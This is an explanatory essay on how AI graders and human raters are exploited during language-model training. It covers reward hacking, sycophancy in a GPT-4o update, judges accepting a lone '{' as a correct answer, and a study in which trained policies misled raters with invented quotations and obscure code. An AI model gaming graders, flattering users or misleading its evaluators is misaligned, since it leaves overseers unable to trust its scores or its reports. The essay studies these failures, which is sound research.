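# How human and AI graders are exploited, and whether they need separate analysis

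## What is a grader, and what counts as exploiting one?

A grader is a person or a program that scores the answers of an AI system. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use graders both to test finished models and to train unfinished ones. Training changes a model in whatever direction raises its score. If the grader makes mistakes, the model can score higher because of those mistakes without doing better work. This can happen with both human and AI graders. Whether the two cases are the same problem affects how developers should look for it and which fixes they should try.

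### How scores train a model

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores instead of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes the process. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and reward signals rate each one. The developer then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

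The update depends only on the score. A correct answer and an answer that merely looks correct get the same push if the grader gives them the same number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write out the usual objective. In simplified notation, training tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · D(policy, starting model)

where x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer and r is the score. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against it. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in pursuit of score. It does nothing to make the score more accurate.

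### Four kinds of grader

Some graders are people paid to score answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank several outputs for the same prompt. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what someone else wanted. Raters may also have little time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

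Users grade replies to their own questions. Unlike hired raters, they know what they meant, but they may well not know the right answer, since they had to ask. The reply also addresses them directly, so any compliment in it is aimed at the grader. Developers receive their verdicts as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks or as choices between two responses shown side by side.

A reward model is a model that learns from recorded preferences to put a number on a new answer. The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

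P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. The data record which answer people chose but not why. The reward model scores a new answer using only the prompt and the answer itself.

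An LLM judge is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict or a score. It often uses a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a typical use, in which no fixed rule can check the answer, so the judge decides whether it agrees with the reference.

Research on reward models and research on LLM judges developed separately. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and the automatic metrics used in model evaluation do the same job under different names, since both take in generated content and return a measure of how good it is. The metrics tend to cover something narrow, such as translation quality, while a reward model has to handle almost any request. "AI grader" is a convenient name for both reward models and LLM judges.

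Ordinary programs can also grade, by running tests on code or checking the final number in a mathematics problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats training with such graders as a separate type, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But if a language model does the checking, it is an AI grader and makes the same kinds of errors as other AI graders.

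### Who does the grading in "human feedback"

Despite its name, the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually relies on a reward model rather than people to score the policy's answers. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and use it to rate the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

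Reward models stand in for human graders mainly because human feedback is expensive. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and their contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on data covering about 33,000 prompts, then used its scores for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Most of the comparisons in the training data were between outputs from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model had to score a policy that was moving away from the answers people had compared.

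This complicates any contrast between human and AI graders. If a policy comes out of RLHF with a bad habit, the raters may have liked bad answers and the reward model learned that preference accurately, or the raters may have judged well and the reward model generalized badly to new kinds of answers. The training run looks the same either way. One way to tell is to show the raters the policy's final answers. If they reject answers that the reward model scored highly, the reward model has added an error of its own.

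Other sources of feedback also use similar substitutes. Wang and colleagues describe training from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human annotators and passes on its own blind spots. In the 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users click on answers they have already received, so some model or formula has to use those clicks to score the new answers that the policy writes in training.

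### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means gaining score through a grader's errors without doing the intended task better. Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, which developers care about, from the proxy reward, which training uses. In their terms, hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards answers that score high on the proxy and low on the true objective. Some formal definitions require true performance to fall, but the looser definition at the start of this paragraph also covers cases where it stays level while the score rises.

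Nobody can observe the true objective directly, so researchers use a gold standard, a more trusted measure such as an exact check of the final answer or a careful reading by an expert. If the gold standard is wrong, a finding of reward hacking based on it may be wrong too.

Lyu and colleagues give a clear example of exploiting a grader. A policy answers a mathematics problem with only "{", and some LLM judges mark this as correct even though they have the reference answer. A policy that learns to reply this way gets full marks from those judges without doing any mathematics.

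Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating someone at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-known case. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

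The word "sycophancy" covers a wide range of behaviour. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found it applied both to answers that defer to a user's position and to answers that flatter the user as a person. Either can happen openly, or through tone, framing and omission. The specialists they surveyed mostly accepted open flattery as sycophancy but disagreed about whether softened criticism counts. The breadth matters for grading because a grader can check an answer that endorses a false date against the facts, but whether the grader was wrong to like a warm answer about a weak poem depends on what one takes the poet's interests to be.

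Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, and so does *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks. This fits cases where training on approval produced the sycophancy. But the two can occur separately, because reward hacking concerns how an answer earns its score and sycophancy concerns how it treats a person. The lone "{" is a reward hack that involves no sycophancy. A model can also pick up deference from its training text before any grader has scored it, and it is then sycophantic without having hacked anything.

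The person being flattered may not be the grader. For example, a hired rater may read an answer that praises a stranger's business plan. If the rater gives the answer a high score, vanity can't be the reason, because the praise was for someone else. Perhaps the rater sees praise as helpful.

### From bias to exploit

Researchers can test a grader without training anything. They submit wrong answers of a certain kind and count how often the grader accepts them as right. The share accepted is the grader's false-positive rate for that kind of answer, and a high rate is evidence of a bias. The rate doesn't measure anything about the policy. A judge might accept a string of gibberish that a given policy would never write, and, as Lyu and colleagues point out, training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces.

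An exploit is a kind of answer that a grader overrates and that a policy comes to produce more often. At the start of training, its chance of becoming more common depends on the grader's false-positive rate and the policy's propensity (how often it already writes such answers). Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two the exposure.

Evidence for an exploit has to include a change over time. In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues count an answer only if it fits a listed pattern and the judge accepts it even though it is wrong by the gold standard. The share of such answers must also be at least five percentage points above its level before training at two evaluations in a row. Measuring from the starting level keeps the judge's original errors out of the count.

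The same test applies to people. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, they have a bias. If a policy's answers then grow longer during training, and the scores rise while the quality does not, the policy has exploited that bias. Neither a survey of raters' tastes nor a list of strings that fool an LLM judge can establish that exploitation occurred.

### Flattered people and tricked machines

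The common view is that people get flattered and machines get tricked. The GPT-4o update and the lone "{" seem to support this. If it is right, evidence should show that exploits of human graders work mainly through agreement, praise and comfort, while exploits of AI graders work through odd strings, formatting and other features with little appeal to a human reader. An exploit that works on one kind of grader should rarely work on the other, and a fix for one should do little for the other.

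There is reason to doubt that flattery works only on human graders, or that it is the only way to exploit them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its performance on video. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators were fooled because they lacked the view they needed, and OpenAI responded by adding visual cues to the scene. Wang and colleagues explain that a reward model that has learned from people who prefer agreement can also give agreement a high score, even though the model has no feelings.

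### What "the same mechanism" could mean

People who say that human and AI graders fail by the same mechanism may have the selection process in mind. The policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Wang and colleagues take this view, arguing that whatever the source of the feedback, training aims at an evaluator that turns a prompt and an answer into a number, and that this number imperfectly tracks what developers want. In this sense the mechanism is the same almost by construction, because training uses a score the same way whether it came from a person or a model. This implies that any grader that makes errors can be exploited, but it doesn't establish whether two graders make similar errors. Human and AI graders can also respond differently during training. A person may notice that answers have become strange and start marking them down,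 while a reward model that developers have stopped updating will keep scoring as before.

The claim could instead be that the same wrong answers get past both human and AI graders. This might happen because a reward model has learned its raters' mistakes, or because both graders rely on superficial signs of quality such as length and a confident tone. If so, an exploit found against one should also work on the other, which researchers call transfer. Testing this requires giving both graders the same answers and comparing each set of verdicts with a gold standard.

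The claim could instead concern what the policy learns. Training might leave it with a narrow habit, such as opening every reply with praise, or with something broader, a representation of the grader that shapes each answer to suit whoever is scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy reward-seeking when it conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper stresses that high reward alone does not prove this, and gives the example of a boat-racing program that looped and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race, with no awareness of its situation. A habit and a representation of the grader can produce identical answers while the grader stays the same.

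Even when two graders make similar errors, the policies trained on them may learn different things. Human raters and an LLM judge could both overrate long answers, for example, and two policies could still learn different ways of padding. Conversely, a reward-seeking policy could apply the same disposition to graders with very different weaknesses, agreeing with a user and adding a stray bracket for a judge. A developer deciding whether an AI grader can replace people needs to know about the graders' errors, while one who has fixed a grader and wants to predict how the policy will behave under another needs to know what the policy learned.

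## How does training find a grader's weak point?

A grader's mistake affects reinforcement learning only when the policy happens to write an answer that triggers it, because no step in training looks for mistakes. Most mistakes never become exploits. Some are too erratic for the policy to learn from, and others occur on answers the policy hardly ever writes.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split an LLM judge's score into three parts:

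score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is error that depends on features of the answer, such as its length or a line that calls it thorough, while noise is random error. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training while average true quality stays level or falls. The equation fits human graders just as well. For example, a rater's preference for long answers adds bias, and occasionally clicking the wrong button adds noise.

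The policy cannot learn to exploit random grading errors, because no way of writing makes a lucky score more likely. Over many answers, lucky and unlucky scores roughly cancel, but the effect of a bias does not. Suppose padding adds one point to any answer, while a correct solution adds two points but the policy finds one only once in twenty attempts. Padding then adds one point per attempt, while trying to solve the problem adds a tenth of a point on average, so training will pick up the padding first.

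To compare bias with noise, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, where an exact check is possible, and built errors into the check. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling Python code and make up its output. Final accuracy was 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a correct checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

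Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Among phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers, common ones made training collapse, while rare ones faded and did no harm, even though the checker would have rewarded them every time.

The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much damage its errors did. In one test, it accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that it covered only answers that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker now made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the policy could drift in a consistent direction.

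Random errors are not always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. Another model in the study collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped.

### Competing with the policy's other answers

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores an answer against the policy's other attempts at the same prompt:

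advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a fixed grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The expected reward is then the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. The share of errors among accepted answers can grow for two reasons. The first is that accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so their influence grows as they become more common. The second is leakage, where a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. Leakage can also work against accepted errors,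 so their share doesn't always grow.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot show whether the grader has accepted wrong answers. Two worlds with the same grader could have identical prompts, answers and scores, even if all the accepted answers are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. A monitor with access only to this record cannot distinguish the two, however much data it has. The proof applies whether a person, a model or a program gives the verdicts.

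For reward models trained on human preferences, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule for when training makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that agree with the user before training. When optimisation is weak,

change in p ≈ strength of optimisation × p(1 − p) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

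The last factor measures the reward model's preference for agreement. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the policy almost never or almost always agrees. A preference for agreement therefore has little effect on a policy that reliably corrects its users, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

To test this, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the rest. This tested only selection, since the model's weights did not change.

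### Predicting the first exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small judge accepted many nonsense answers in tests, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit this weakness. A policy did exploit a more accurate version of the same judge.

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict such outcomes before training. They measured how often each of seven LLM judges accepted 14 patterns of empty or deceptive answer across 471 mathematics problems. The patterns, 13 of which came from Huang and colleagues, include "{", random characters, the single word "True", fake system notices, and claims of correctness with no working. The judges differed widely. A small model built for checking answers accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while a much larger general model accepted "{" on 85% but almost never accepted the other patterns.

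The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely wrote such answers unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any pattern. Lyu and colleagues therefore made the policy more likely to write them. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so every pattern appeared at every percentage, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

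They then carried out 36 main GRPO runs of 300 steps, with 256 answers per step and the judge's verdict as the only reward. Three were controls without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues express exposure as a count per step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by false-positive rate alone would have predicted the first one exploited in 6 of those 12 runs, and ranking by propensity alone in 2. In 5 runs, the pattern exploited first ranked highest only on the product of the two measures.

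Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. Six used only two planted patterns, one that the policy wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer might patch a known flaw. The policy exploited the judge in all ten runs.

| Runs with exploitation | Exposure correct | False-positive rate alone correct | Propensity alone correct |
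|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before the first exploit took hold, as one would expect if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to spread.

The false-positive rate is still a useful warning. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one about 94% of the time, compared with about 97% for exposure. Exposure had a clearer advantage in predicting which of several risky patterns would be exploited first.

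The results help explain the case from Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. The judges' accuracy was measured on the policy's ordinary answers, so it gave little indication of how they would treat a stray bracket.

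### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, although the judges accepted the planted patterns just as often on easy ones.

This may be because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers in its group. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and about two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different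 sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

A pattern can even lose ground while collecting rewards. If the judge accepts 65% of the policy's answers overall and 60% of those that follow the pattern, the pattern does worse than average. Lyu and colleagues allow for this with a second score:

expected advantage = propensity × (false-positive rate − overall acceptance rate) / standard deviation

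This score also ranked the first exploit highest in all 12 main runs, and it better predicted that patterns on easy problems would stay rare. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, it is equivalent to the rule of Shapira and colleagues, because propensity p times the pattern's lead over the overall average equals p(1 − p) times its lead over all other answers. The same arithmetic therefore applies to both a reward model that has learned people's taste for agreement and a judge that accepts "{".

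### How another exploit can take over

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first exploit. As that exploit spreads, it raises the average score in each group. Eventually most of the responses being compared use the exploit, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can spread.

In two runs against the same judge, the policy first exploited "{", which the judge accepted on 69% of problems. It began exploiting "Thought process:", which the judge accepted on 86%, 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other. By the end of both runs, "Thought process:" had replaced "{". In all six runs that had a later exploit, that exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the first. The later pattern can replace the first only if the policy keeps writing it. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's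 answers, and the first exploit was not replaced.

### How far the results reach

Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and they looked only for patterns they already knew. A larger policy might find other patterns. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. Each of the six runs with two planted patterns started from a different version, which makes the overall result more convincing.

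The planting is a bigger limitation, because it shows that propensity matters but not how propensities arise in ordinary training. Without it, no pattern took hold within 300 steps. But exploits can emerge without planting. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Lyu and colleagues used no human graders in their experiments. The exposure formula could use a human false-positive rate, but the formula keeps that rate fixed, and the real rate may fall as people learn to recognize a trick.

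### A worked example with two graders

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a policy writes 256 answers per step to very hard problems. The graders are people and an LLM judge, and neither accepts much except two kinds of bad answer. Confident padding makes up 4% of the policy's answers, and an empty opener, such as "Let's solve this step by step" with nothing after it, makes up 1%. People accept the padding 30% of the time and never accept the opener. The LLM judge accepts the padding 20% of the time and the opener 90%. People could hardly grade 256 answers at every step, so a reward model stands in for them and reproduces their verdicts exactly.

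| Answer | Propensity | Exposure with people | Exposure with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident padding | 4% | 3.07 | 2.05 |
| Empty opener | 1% | 0 | 2.30 |
| Empty opener, if rarer | 0.8% | 0 | 1.84 |

If the policy writes the opener in 1% of answers, exposure predicts that it will first exploit people through padding and the judge through the opener. An observer might conclude that people and machines have different weaknesses. If the policy writes the opener in 0.8% of answers, exposure predicts that it will exploit both through padding first, and the observer might conclude that they share a weakness. The graders are the same in both cases, and only the frequency of the opener differs.

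The match might not last. Once padding has spread, the opener could still become dominant in training with the judge but not in training with people, because the judge accepts it far more often. Someone who compared only the first exploits would miss this difference.

The prediction also depends on how hard the problems are. If the judge accepted 15% of all answers, padding would do only slightly better than average, and the opener would have the highest expected-advantage score even at 0.8%. The policy's first exploits would then differ between the graders at both propensities.

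### Compression, amplification and co-adaptation

The survey by Wang and colleagues offers a broader explanation of reward hacking, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. In this account, a grader compresses the many things people want from an answer into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Training then amplifies the error by pushing the policy towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. The policy and the grader may also adapt to each other as developers revise the grader and the policy adjusts, which can leave the two with shared blind spots.

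Amplification fits the experiments well, and propensity roughly measures how easily a particular policy can produce an answer. Co-adaptation does not seem necessary, because the policy exploited the judges in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues even though those judges never changed. Co-adaptation matters more for what happens after developers try to repair a grader.

The hypothesis predicts that graders share a common problem but have different weak points, because every grader compresses what people want but each loses different information. According to the survey, a single score based on human preferences may reward an authoritative tone or neat formatting, while an AI judge adds linguistic biases of its own. A program that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

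Compression describes some of these failures better than others. Raters who reward length have arguably let one sign of quality stand in for many. A judge that checks answers against a reference has a much simpler task, because a single number can fully record whether they match. If it accepts "{" when the reference answer is 12, it has made an error. Wang and colleagues include limited model capacity among the causes of compression, so their hypothesis can cover this case, but "compression" then means little more than "error". The distinction affects the remedy, because a more capable judge might stop accepting "{" but would not settle how to weigh brevity against thoroughness.

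The hypothesis also doesn't include acceptance rates. To predict whether human graders and an AI grader would lead the same policy to the same exploit, researchers would need to measure how often each accepts the answers the policy writes.

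## Which wrong answers get past people hired to check them?

To reject a wrong answer, a rater has to find something wrong with it. This takes time, attention, knowledge of the subject and access to the evidence, any of which a hired rater may lack. Raters may therefore often accept wrong answers that they would have caught with another ten minutes or the right document.

### What raters lack

In 2023, subcontractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot told Bloomberg that they had too little time and training. The answers covered topics such as medicine dosages and state laws, according to a summary by OnLabor (2023). Raters, some of whom earned $14 an hour, said they didn't know enough to tell whether the answers were true. Google said in response to a later Guardian report that raters help it measure its systems but do not "directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in Futurism's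 *AI Grunt Work*). If so, these raters' mistakes can make a model look better than it is, but a model can't learn to exploit them during training.

Graders' attention is limited even in short tasks. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 paid annotators to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. The annotators missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of a substitute that called Lucifer a planet. The experiment suggests that a plausible written reason is weak evidence of careful reading, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

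Screening and bonuses don't guarantee attention either. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) screened crowdworkers and offered them a bonus for passing a simple, visible attention check, but only 24% passed.

Researchers who recheck human verdicts find errors in both directions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful and counted 8 as failures. It applied its own guidelines, so some of the disagreement may reflect a different standard. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in texts, and only 45.3% of the 108 marks rechecked were correct.

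Some of these errors may be noise, but raters also have consistent preferences. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A policy could exploit that preference by adding references.

### An experiment with paid raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to reject. They used two tasks where they could check the answers independently.

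The first was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading it all at an ordinary pace would take perhaps 15 minutes, so they had to search it or rely on the argument. The answers treated as correct came from several people who had answered without a time limit.

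The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems. The policy wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The gold standard was APPS's own tests, about 34 per problem.

The raters were fairly skilled and had a financial reason to try. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python for the programming task. They had already dropped candidates who cheated, worked carelessly or agreed blindly with the model in a practice round. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program.

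None of these people scored answers during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model fitted to human judgments of the same kind of argument. They trained another against a general reward model fitted to users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing responses from two models.

For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

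Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Approval rose in all three setups, with little or no gain in correctness.

| Setup | Rise in approval | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
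| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, raters' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the policy was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's answers (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

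Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for actual correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and raters' false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the answers misled people

On the reading task, the policy made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up before training was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it looked authoritative. One argument that open-access journals would increase publishers' funds included invented quotations with figures for gains to the British and Australian economies. The figures did not concern publishers' income, but a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing with the answer. In other cases, the policy quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong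 answer, so even a rater who looked them up could be misled.

The trained policy also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and raters noticed. After training, the faults in its arguments were subtler, such as a causal claim that didn't follow.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. Raters often looked first for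 lines that crash on unusual inputs, and the trained policy wrote fewer of them.

In each case, training removed faults that people knew how to spot and left others in place. These methods tricked the raters without flattering them, and raters were most vulnerable when they couldn't check a claim in the time they had. This experiment therefore doesn't fit the common view that people get flattered while machines get tricked.

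### The failed replication

Other researchers later re-ran the reading experiment using the published code and found serious problems with the training. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but never the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in an appendix but do not discuss the missing story in the main text.

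The policy had a similar problem, because the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in about 86 to 88% of cases they did not. The policy could do little on those questions except guess and argue for its guess more persuasively.

With the original setup, the critics also saw reward rise and accuracy fall slightly. They then gave both the reward model and the policy the full story, replaced the original language model, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training from about 49% to above 70%, whereas it had stayed at roughly 50% in the original experiment.

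Another run kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story from the reward model and again shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains much of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern. The critics defined reward hacking as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy, which excludes a policy that learned to argue more persuasively while its accuracy stayed level.

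The critics did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure whether the repaired policy's wrong answers mislead raters. They also tested only the general reward model on the reading task. They inspected the code for the programming experiment without re-running the full experiment, and found that it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

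The original authors replied that they had made the supervision flawed on purpose. People with little time can't check every answer against a long text, so they used a reward model without the text to stand in for such people. They said that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies have too little computing power to avoid it. They also said that they had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. The critics noted that judges in the debate experiments that inspired the design had help that this reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations.

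### What survives

The reply's point about hurried raters gives some reason to withhold the full story from the reward model, as a crude way to represent such raters, but no reason to withhold it from the policy. A developer worried about hurried raters would want to know what happens when the policy has the full story and the grader does not. Neither group tested this. In the original experiment both lacked the full story, and the critics either restored it to both or withheld it from both.

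The claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people is therefore much weaker than it first appeared, at least for the reading task. The increases of about 24 percentage points in false positives are probably larger than they would be in a training run where the policy could learn the right answers.

The human measurements hold regardless of why the trained policies wrote wrong answers. Experienced raters with a financial incentive and a three-minute limit accepted 65 to 70% of those answers, on questions that people with unlimited time could settle.

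The programming result is better supported, though nobody has replicated it. The reward closely resembled the raters' habit of running a few simple tests, and the policy learned to write programs that passed such tests without solving the problem. But Wen and colleagues built in that resemblance deliberately, so their experiment shows that a policy can exploit people who test too little, not that a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences would lead a policy to do so.

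### Errors of omission

More recent studies have mostly shown people AI answers without training a policy on their verdicts, so they can identify biases but not exploits.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked each of 800 crowdworkers whether one AI explanation contained a factual or logical error. The explanations justified moral judgements about a scene shown in a picture and described in text. The researchers had altered some by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

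| Explanation | Share of participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. If so, the low figure partly reflects a reasonable reading.

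Participants who missed an error agreed with the AI's verdict almost as much as those who read an unaltered explanation (an average of 4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the error averaged 3.30.

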